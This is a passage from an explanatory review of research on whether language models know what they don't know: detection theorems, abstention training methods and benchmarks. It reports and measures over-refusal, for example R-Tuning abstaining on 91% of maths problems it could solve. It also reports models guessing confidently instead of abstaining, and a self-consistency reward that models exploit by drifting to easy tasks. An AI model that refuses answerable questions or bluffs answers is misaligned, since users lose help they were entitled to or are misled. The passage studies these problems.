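Aijaz and colleagues' probes became less accurate as the models grew, from 0.95 for the smallest to 0.89 for the largest. A larger model's knowledge may be harder to read from a single set of activations. The larger models also knew more of the obscure facts, so a more ordinary explanation is that their known and unknown facts were more alike. The comparison involves only three models from two families, and other studies don't find a decline. Kadavath and colleagues' estimates improved with size, semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues' margin was generally more accurate in the larger model of each family.

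There is stronger evidence that learned signals weaken on new kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than its training questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples. Nguyen and colleagues' small network still beat the margin on two new collections of questions, but by 6.9 percentage points instead of 12.2. Both collections again tested whether a question was answerable.

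Kadavath and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They trained P(IK) either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks in the table, and measured its AUROC on all five.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
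| School mathematics problems in words | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic, but it was only slightly better than guessing on the last two tasks. When predicting the last word of a passage, it gave low estimates for almost every passage, including those the model could complete. Training on more tasks helped even with the mathematics problems, which were new to both versions. But the first version had mostly underestimated its chances on those problems, while the second overestimated them. Applying a correction for the first version's underestimates to the second would have made its overestimates worse.

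## Whether a system can detect what it was never shown

Kadavath and colleagues found that a signal that works on one kind of question may fail on another. Every proposal faces a version of this problem, because a system learns the boundary of its knowledge from examples inside it and then has to apply that boundary to inputs outside it. Some researchers hope these examples can be enough, while others argue that somebody has to supply assumptions about what lies outside, or examples of it.

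### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) puts the question in mathematical form. A system trains on examples from a known source. It then receives a mixture in which an unknown share α of the inputs come from a new source, absent from training, and it has to flag those and classify the rest. Detection is learnable if some method's error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of sources the designer wants to cover.

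Two clusters are enough to show how this can fail. Suppose each input is a number, known inputs fall evenly between 0 and 2, and new ones fall evenly between 1 and 3. The best detector accepts anything below 1 and flags anything above 2, but its best policy between 1 and 2 depends on α:

| Share of inputs that are new (α) | Errors if it accepts the overlap | Errors if it flags the overlap |
|---|---|---|
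| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

All the training examples come from the known cluster, so they contain no information about α. They would also look the same if the new cluster lay between −1 and 1, and the detector would have to make the same choice about a different region. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, detection is not learnable if the sources can overlap like this, so no method works for every possible pair of sources. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on α, so not knowing where the new cluster lies is enough to cause the failure.

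Images that look different can still overlap in a network's feature space, as images of dogs and cats did when Li and colleagues tested distance scores.

Keeping the two sources apart does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly over a billion numbers between 0 and 1, and new inputs are always the same number, which is also in that range but not among the billion. After 1,000 training examples, a detector has seen at most 1,000 of the known numbers. It would flag nearly all known inputs if it flagged every number it hadn't seen, but it would miss every new input if it accepted unseen numbers. A large enough training set would solve this case, but the known inputs could instead be spread over a trillion numbers or more.

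In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a similar construction to show that no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) for all pairs of sources that don't overlap, where α is the share of inputs that are new. If half of the inputs are new, that is 25%. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection would be learnable whenever a perfect detector existed within a class of rules simple enough for ordinary learning. The construction disproves this with a class of simple rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one.

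### Assumptions that make detection possible

Detection becomes learnable if the designer can rule out enough possibilities in advance. The two groups identify several assumptions that would do this:

- There is a gap of known size. If every new input is more than a distance τ from all known ones, the system can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a new input, and it flags fewer known ones as its training set grows. If the known inputs also fit into a region of limited size, the designer can work out beforehand how many examples will be enough.
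- New inputs don't pile up in one place. If their density can change only gradually, very few of them can be close to a known input. This rules out the example above, where every new input was the same number.
- Known inputs fill a region without holes or dents. The system can then accept anything that lies between its training examples. This still fails if nearly all the known inputs lie on the edge of the region. If they lie on a circle, for instance, a polygon drawn through the training examples misses almost all of the rest of the circle.
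- The number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard networks and sources that don't overlap, detection is learnable only in this case, and that the network must also be large enough.

Digital images meet the last condition, but there are too many possible images for the theorem to help much in practice. Assuming a gap is more useful, and distance methods rely on roughly this assumption. But training examples can't confirm that the gap exists, because they all lie on one side of it.

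These theorems concern guarantees across many possible sources, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular kind of novelty. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have convenient properties, which would fit the large difference between "far" and "near" test sets. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms.

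### Avoiding errors with the help of unlabelled inputs

A system can sometimes judge a batch of inputs together instead of one at a time. In the example with a billion numbers, a batch of 1,000 test inputs could reveal the new source, because one unfamiliar number would keep appearing while the others hardly ever repeated. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each scan might look normal on its own, but a large group of similar scans would be suspicious.

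In their setting, the system receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which can be anything. It may abstain. They assume that one true rule gives the correct label for every input and belongs to the hypothesis class, as in KWIK learning. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
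2. Search for a rival rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining test inputs until no such rival exists, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

When the algorithm stops, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the test inputs. If it were wrong on more, the true rule would be a rival, and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it should rarely abstain on later inputs from the same source. The tank network would abstain on cloudy Soviet tanks if the batch contained enough of them, because the shape rule would then be a rival.

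The system stays useful because it searches for rival rules that disagree often. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that a system that abstained whenever any two surviving rules disagreed might abstain on every test input, even if nothing had changed since training.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension v, a measure of how flexible the hypothesis class is: the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With n examples of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε and the abstention rate on P is at most ε, where

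ε = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For v = 10 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee for a system with 100,000 examples of each kind is at most about 20% errors and 10% abstentions. With ten million of each kind, the limits are about 2.3% and 1.2%.

The second limit applies to familiar inputs. On the test inputs themselves, the system may have to abstain far more often:

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + distance between P and Q.

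The distance here is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If 30% of test inputs come from a region missing from the training data and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.3, and the system may abstain on about 31% of test inputs. If no test input resembles the training data, it may abstain on all of them. No method could guarantee much better, because a system trained only on copies of one input has no basis for answering anything else.

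Kalai and Kanade put a price on these abstentions, as Chow did. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs d, their method has an average loss of at most

d × (distance between P and Q) + 2v log₂(3n)/n.

With d = 0.2, a distance of 0.3, v = 10 and n = 100,000, this comes to about 0.064. Abstaining on exactly the 30% of inputs from the missing region would give a loss of 0.06, so not knowing where that region is adds only about 0.004. The method achieves this by choosing its abstentions to minimise the worst loss that any rule consistent with the training labels could cause.

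Training a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, and abstaining on whatever it recognises as new, can fail even though it may seem simpler. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an example with four points on a circle. The training inputs are at 12 and 6 o'clock, the test adds 3 and 9 o'clock, and every classifier is a straight line through the centre. No such line has both old points on one side and both new ones on the other. Kalai and Kanade solve this by first dividing the inputs by the label the original classifier gives them. Each half then contains one old point and one new one, which a line can separate.

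These results don't contradict Fang and colleagues' theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues give the system a sample of what it will face and ask it only to avoid wrong labels, so it can label a new kind of input as long as the label is correct. But the guarantee assumes that every input has a correct label among those the system knows, so it doesn't directly cover an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. In a small handwriting experiment, a version of the method that trained only on lower-case letters abstained mostly on capitals and stayed accurate on the rest.

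The system must also either have the test inputs in advance or be able to revise its answers later. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, some from a fixed but unknown source and others from an adversary. The system sees the correct label after each input, and abstentions count against it only when the input comes from the fixed source. Earlier work had shown that, for some very simple classes, any method must make on the order of √T errors or √T needless abstentions over T inputs, which is about a thousand for a million inputs.

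Montasser's algorithm uses pairs of rules that enclose the possible answers from above and below, and abstains when the two rules in a pair differ. Even if the true rule is not in the hypothesis class, the algorithm can keep needless abstentions, and errors beyond those of the best available rule, to the order of T^(2/3) each, where T is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, this is about 10,000 of each, before multiplying by factors that depend on the class.

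### Training on stand-ins for the unknown

A designer who has no sample of what the system will face can use a substitute. Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds examples from outside the known classes to the training data. A classifier of cats and dogs might also train on pictures of furniture and landscapes, with a penalty for favouring either class on them:

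loss = loss on cats and dogs + λ × (departure from 50/50 on the stand-ins),

where λ sets how much the stand-ins count. After training, low confidence should indicate an unfamiliar picture. Garov and Chaudhuri note that methods of this kind often perform better than those without outside examples.

The stand-ins solve only part of the problem. Suppose known inputs lie between 0 and 2 and the stand-ins between 5 and 10. Any boundary between 2 and 5 separates the two groups, so a new input at 3 could fall on either side. The stand-ins provide no information about an input at −3. Similarly, a classifier that has learned to be unsure about furniture may still be confident that a raccoon is a cat.

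Related experiments suggest that training on stand-ins for unfamiliar data helps most when the real novelty resembles them. Li and colleagues' detectors got worse on other unfamiliar datasets when tuned to one, and Balachandran's successful classifiers had trained on the same kind of novelty that the test contained. This evidence is indirect, because neither experiment used outlier exposure.

### Asking about things that don't exist

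Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a topic they were never shown. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 62,411 concepts. They made technical terms by joining parts of real words and putting the result into a real phrase. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events, works and places, they combined a common pattern with a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". They kept only concepts that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search of a subset found that 4.6% seemed to exist anyway, but removing those did not change the findings.

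They then asked models whether each concept existed, or asked a question that assumed it did. Another language model judged the responses and counted a failure when a model answered instead of abstaining. The table gives failure rates for about a thousand invented terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
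| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash could usually tell that a term was invented when asked whether it existed, yet it often explained the term when asked what it meant. Explaining an invented term therefore doesn't show that the model can't detect that it is invented. Low failure rates can also mislead, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on common real ones. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions and found invented or incorrect claims about related subjects in 11.

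Invented concepts are a more useful test if they predict how models treat real but obscure ones. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of concepts, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those on rare concepts and 0.306 with those on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but said the question didn't apply to it.

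This is fairly good evidence that testing a model on invented concepts can predict how cautious it will be about rare ones. If general caution alone explained the result, the correlation with common concepts should also have been strong. But the comparison measures how often models abstain, not how often they are right, and abstaining on a rare disease the model knows about would be a mistake. The similarity also suggests that models respond to how unfamiliar a name is rather than to whether the thing exists. If so, a threshold strict enough to reject most invented concepts would also reject many rare real ones, much as happens with the two overlapping clusters.

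A web search can help with invented concepts because it finds nothing about them. Jung and Gonen warn that it may help less with rare ones, because it may return a few pages on a concept the model has learned very little about.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that every computable language model must hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument, which defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable true answer, and proves that no model can avoid this on all inputs. If that is right, Müller and colleagues write, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose hallucination rather than eliminate it.

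Mohsin and colleagues prove their version by constructing a truth that contradicts every model. The proof doesn't show that a given model must be wrong about the questions people actually ask, because the answers to those questions weren't chosen to contradict it.

Their argument from the halting problem doesn't depend on an artificial truth. The problem is to determine whether a computer program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose a model always answered "stops" or "runs forever" and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could put the correct answers for the programs it got wrong in a table, consult the table first, and use the model for all other programs. This combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

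That proof allows only two answers. A system that can also say "I don't know" could run the program for a million steps, answer "stops" if the program stops in that time, and abstain otherwise. It would never give a false answer, and neither would Kalai and colleagues' program with a calculator and a database.

Turing's result does limit how much a system that never errs can answer. Such a system must abstain on infinitely many programs, because otherwise a finite table could again fill in the missing answers and solve the halting problem. But someone could always add the correct answer for one more program without introducing an error, so no error-free system for the halting problem is as complete as possible.

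## Whether training can make a model stop where its knowledge stops

A language model may hold a usable signal that it lacks a fact and still answer. Since 2023, researchers have tried to correct this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Ask the model many questions whose answers are on record.
2. Sort them into "known" questions, which it got right, and "unknown" ones, which it got wrong.
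3. Keep the correct answers to the known questions, and replace the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) was an early version of this training. The researchers had the model answer each question once, then added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. In a variant, they replaced the answer altogether when the model had got it wrong, and later papers often use the name R-Tuning for this variant.

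*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) labels a trivia question as known to Llama-2-7b-chat only if the model answers it correctly in all ten of ten attempts. After training, the model either answered correctly or rightly declined on up to 79% of test questions. But fine-tuning on these labels also made it decline some questions it could have answered.

### Training on facts the model lacks

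Developers could instead train the model to give the correct answers to the unknown questions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that this can do harm. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did so it got more test questions wrong, although these were about other facts. A simple formula fitted the results well:

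accuracy in % ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the training set. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the formula gives 36.4%. If it learns only the known half, the formula gives 40.6%.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of this damage. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4% of all test questions, but right answers also fell, from 43.0% to 36.3%.

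Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a habit of answering without knowledge. A follow-up by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, suggests that the hallucinations come from forgetting instead. As a model learned new facts, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known fell by about 15 percentage points. Invented facts about things with realistic names caused a lot of forgetting, while facts about random codes caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. A habit of answering without knowledge should have developed in both cases. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier outputs reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points. Developers can therefore add facts with little forgetting, but this doesn't teach a model to decline questions it can't answer.

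### Lucky guesses in the labels

The recipe labels a question as known if the model answers it correctly and unknown otherwise, but either label can be wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. It guesses about 20 correctly, so about a quarter of the 80 questions labeled known are lucky guesses, and training on them rewards guessing. A model can also know an answer but be marked wrong because it gave the answer in the wrong format.

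Asking ten times removes nearly all the lucky guesses, since ten independent guesses on a yes-or-no question have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being right. But requiring all ten answers to be right can also exclude questions the model usually answers correctly. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time will get it right ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, that question would usually be labeled unknown, and the model would be trained to withhold its answer.

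An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's own activations to discard the doubtful cases. Their method, GeoDe, works as follows:

1. Ask the model 10,000 trivia questions and sort them by whether it got them right.
2. Train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it answers.
3. For each of the remaining questions, about 78,000, calculate the distance from the probe's dividing line, d = (w · x + b)/‖w‖. Here x is the activations, and w and b are what the probe has learned. A positive d means that the probe predicts a right answer.
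4. Keep the quarter of questions farthest from the line. Fine-tune the model to give the correct answer where d is positive and "I don't know" where it is negative.

The "gray zone" is the area near the line, where known and unknown questions overlap. For the tenth of questions closest to the line, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than guessing.

An and colleagues measure success with a reliability score out of 100. A model scores well only if it still answers what it got right before training and declines to answer what it got wrong. They trained only on TriviaQA, so the other three datasets test whether the result holds beyond it.

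| Questions | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning → GeoDe | Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning → GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 → 64.0 | 58.7 → 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 → 68.3 | 59.3 → 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 → 30.7 | 21.0 → 21.7 |

GeoDe did better in every case, though sometimes by less than a point. When An and colleagues instead trained Qwen on the quarter of questions nearest the line, its TriviaQA score fell to 73.2, which supports their view that the labels there are noisy. A simpler filter, which kept only questions the model got right on all ten tries or wrong on all ten, produced nearly half of the gain, with a score of 76.2. A second version of GeoDe, which reads the activations at the end of the answer, scored 75.6.

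### Rewards for holding back

Fixed labels can also become outdated, because what a model knows can change during training. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current attempts. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, which encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 50%.

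The model responds to each question several times, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. A single abstention scores above average if the other responses are wrong and below average if they are right. Training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining on questions it fails and answering those it can get right, without anyone labelling the questions in advance.

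The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B answering without documents to consult, averaged over four sets of questions. Training used only one of these sets, CRAG.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward that treats abstaining as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained about equally often, but TruthRL kept nearly all the right answers, so it was much better at choosing when to abstain. On CRAG with retrieved documents, errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Results on CRAG got worse when the model received an extra reward for abstaining on questions it had failed 256 times before training. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model learns.

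Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. If the reward for abstaining is a, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than a, which means when p is above (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions at these rewards, and its error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Wei and colleagues say that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their measure also gives abstentions a value of 0. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2.

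Reinforcement learning can also produce too much abstention. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) attributes this to reward being easier to earn on unanswerable examples. The model only has to abstain when the supplied documents are insufficient, but when they are sufficient it has to decide to answer and then get the answer right. The paper's remedy is to mix irrelevant documents into the answerable examples, so that the model practises answering from messy evidence.

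### Rewards for stating the right probability

TruthRL builds one threshold into the model. A model that stated an accurate probability would let each user choose their own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

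reward = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so the model scores best by reporting the true probability. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it reports 70%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. Reporting the true probability gives an average score of p², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

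Some other penalties for bad forecasts would not have this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that stated the true probability would earn

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is about −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong, so the model would do better to give a false answer and report 0% confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about a set of paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed for the answers. They then tested it on those questions and on six other tasks.

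| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tasks, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a user who applied an 80% threshold could be badly misled. Training with the ordinary reward made calibration on those tasks worse than before training.

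*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) needs no answer key, unlike TruthRL and RLCR. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with its own earlier judgements 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%. The paper reports this 9.4-point gain as 28%, which is the relative increase.

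A model that labelled every task feasible would be perfectly consistent, so the reward doesn't require the judgements to be true. Kale and Dhami noticed the models drifting towards very simple or needlessly complex tasks, on which it was easy to be consistent, and added filters to remove those tasks. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama's score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 out of 100. This suggests that the model learned something beyond consistency, but the only comparison is with the model before this training.

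### What preference training does

Most chatbots also go through preference training, which makes them more likely to give responses that people or a scoring model prefer. Its effect on calibration is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence that reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. They also cite a finding that, after training on human preferences, the confidence that models express in words is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

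Wei and colleagues included such training among their comparisons. Without documents, it reduced Llama's error rate on CRAG, the dataset used for training, from 44.5% to 35.3%, but raised it on the other three datasets. On Natural Questions, the error rate rose from 49.2% to 60.8%.

Whether a model learns to abstain when it doesn't know an answer depends on which responses its training rewards. Cheng and colleagues built pairs of responses in which a right answer was preferred to "I don't know" if the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer if it didn't. Training on these pairs reduced the needless refusals that fine-tuning had caused. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared successive training stages of the Tülu models. Training after pretraining generally helped them abstain, though not when a question left out necessary context. The stage that rewarded verifiably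 correct answers made abstention worse.

### Fewer errors and worse service

Over-refusal means withholding an answer that the model would have got right. It can outweigh a large drop in errors. Wei and colleagues took models trained on CRAG's factual questions and gave them GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
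| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning cut errors by more than half, but it also removed nearly all the right answers. If a right answer earns a user 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses c points, then over 100 problems the original model scores 83.0 − 16.3c and the R-Tuned one scores 2.4 − 6.4c. These are equal when c is about 8.1, so users are worse off with R-Tuning unless an error does more than eight times as much harm as a right answer does good. For a student who weighs the two equally, the score falls from 66.7 to −4.0, which is lower than the 0 a program would score by always saying "I don't know". This version of R-Tuning counted a question as unknown only if the model had failed it 256 times, so strict labels don't explain the loss of right answers.

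A summary score can hide such losses. An and colleagues also tested models on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. The version of GeoDe that reads the end of the answer had the best reliability score, 69.3, with 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong. A method that used the probe to sort questions but discarded none of them scored 61.0, with 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong. Per hundred questions, GeoDe gave 11.5 fewer right answers and 3.8 fewer wrong ones, so users should prefer it only if they consider an error more than three times as bad as a right answer is good. An and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model to abstain inherently risks making it refuse too often.

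*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that can consult documents, concludes that fine-tuning models to abstain makes them better at declining unanswerable questions only by making them attempt fewer answerable ones. One of its examples is *Abstain-R1* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that also rewards a model for explaining why it can't answer. The Abstain-R1 model correctly abstained 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a demanding comparison for a model with only 3 billion parameters, abstained correctly just as often and attempted 78.7%.

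Another method, Trust-Align, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's answer accuracy from 57.9% to 24.5%. Some of that loss occurs because Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge.

### Whether the lesson carries over

Zhang and colleagues described refusal as a "meta-skill" that a model can apply to new tasks. Wen and colleagues list this possibility as a question for future research. Zhang and colleagues' results on new topics were mixed. They scored, from 0 to 100, how well a model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. On unfamiliar kinds of factual question, R-Tuning scored 77.3 with a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 64.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning, at 74.6 compared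 with 78.1.

The mathematics results show that a learned boundary can fit new questions badly. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trained models on questions about time, also found that abstention was hard to transfer to other datasets, and that reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that later fine-tuning can erode learned abstention.

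More varied training seems to help. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) tested a probe trained on one dataset to decide when to abstain. On a new dataset, the probe wrongly abstained on 26.9% of the answerable items. That rate fell to 9.9% when the same number of training examples came from two datasets.

Most of these experiments used English questions, so they provide little evidence about whether abstention carries over to other languages. It may not, since Llama-3.1-8B answers "I don't know" about ten times as often in Arabic as in English.

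Models may also be learning to react to unfamiliar names. After GeoDe training, Qwen3 8B declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities, compared with 78.2% after R-Tuning. On questions that contradict common sense about familiar things, the rates were almost identical, at 67.6% and 67.5%. An and colleagues suggest that familiar subjects give models an illusion of knowledge.

The best evidence of transfer comes from questions that lack necessary information. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained models on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the rate for the first 16 minutes. They gave a frozen copy of each model the same problem with an instruction to abstain if it was unanswerable. They then trained the original to make its word choices more like the copy's, in ten updates of 32 attempts each.

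After training, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. With the instruction alone and no training, the figures were 74.8% and 90.3%. The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. It disappeared when Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the training problem, so the model was not just reacting to payphones or arithmetic. A reader can spot a missing rate in the text of a question, but Li and Gu did not test questions such as a stranger's birthday, where the text does not show whether the model has learned the date.

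Another experiment shows that a model can become much more likely to say "I don't know" without getting any better at recognising what it doesn't know. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) used only question-answering tests to find a direction in models' activations that made them abstain more. Strengthening it raised abstention to 88–98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about recent events, but also raised it from 8–14% to 64–90% on small talk. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model replied that there was no prior conversation or context. The researchers added this direction artificially, so the result doesn't show that abstention training has the same effect.

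## Whether more capable models overstep less

Special training can change when a model abstains, but most work on AI aims to make models more capable in general. If more capable models also overstepped less, the problem would shrink even without special training.

More capable models may overstep less, because judging whether you know something is itself a task, and better models do most tasks better. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models estimated their own chances of being right more accurately. The opposing view is that a model can know more without getting better at holding back when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing, so a developer who trains towards those tests could produce a model that knows more but guesses just as readily when it is unsure.

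If restraint comes with ability, a better model should give wrong answers to a smaller share of the questions it still can't answer. If restraint is a separate trait, that share could go up or down.

### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures this share. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built it. The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. A language-model agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones.

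Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, "25" is partially right and "28.0" is wrong. If a model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted. Models have no search or other tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

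Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of right, partially right, wrong and withheld answers. The three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so by Chow's rule a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

A hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers are false.

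If A is the accuracy in percent and H is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

net score = A − H × (100 − A).

A model's net score can therefore rise a lot without any change in how it treats questions it can't answer. If H is 0.5, for example, a model scores 10 at 40% accuracy and 70 at 80% accuracy.

### From 4.8 to 67

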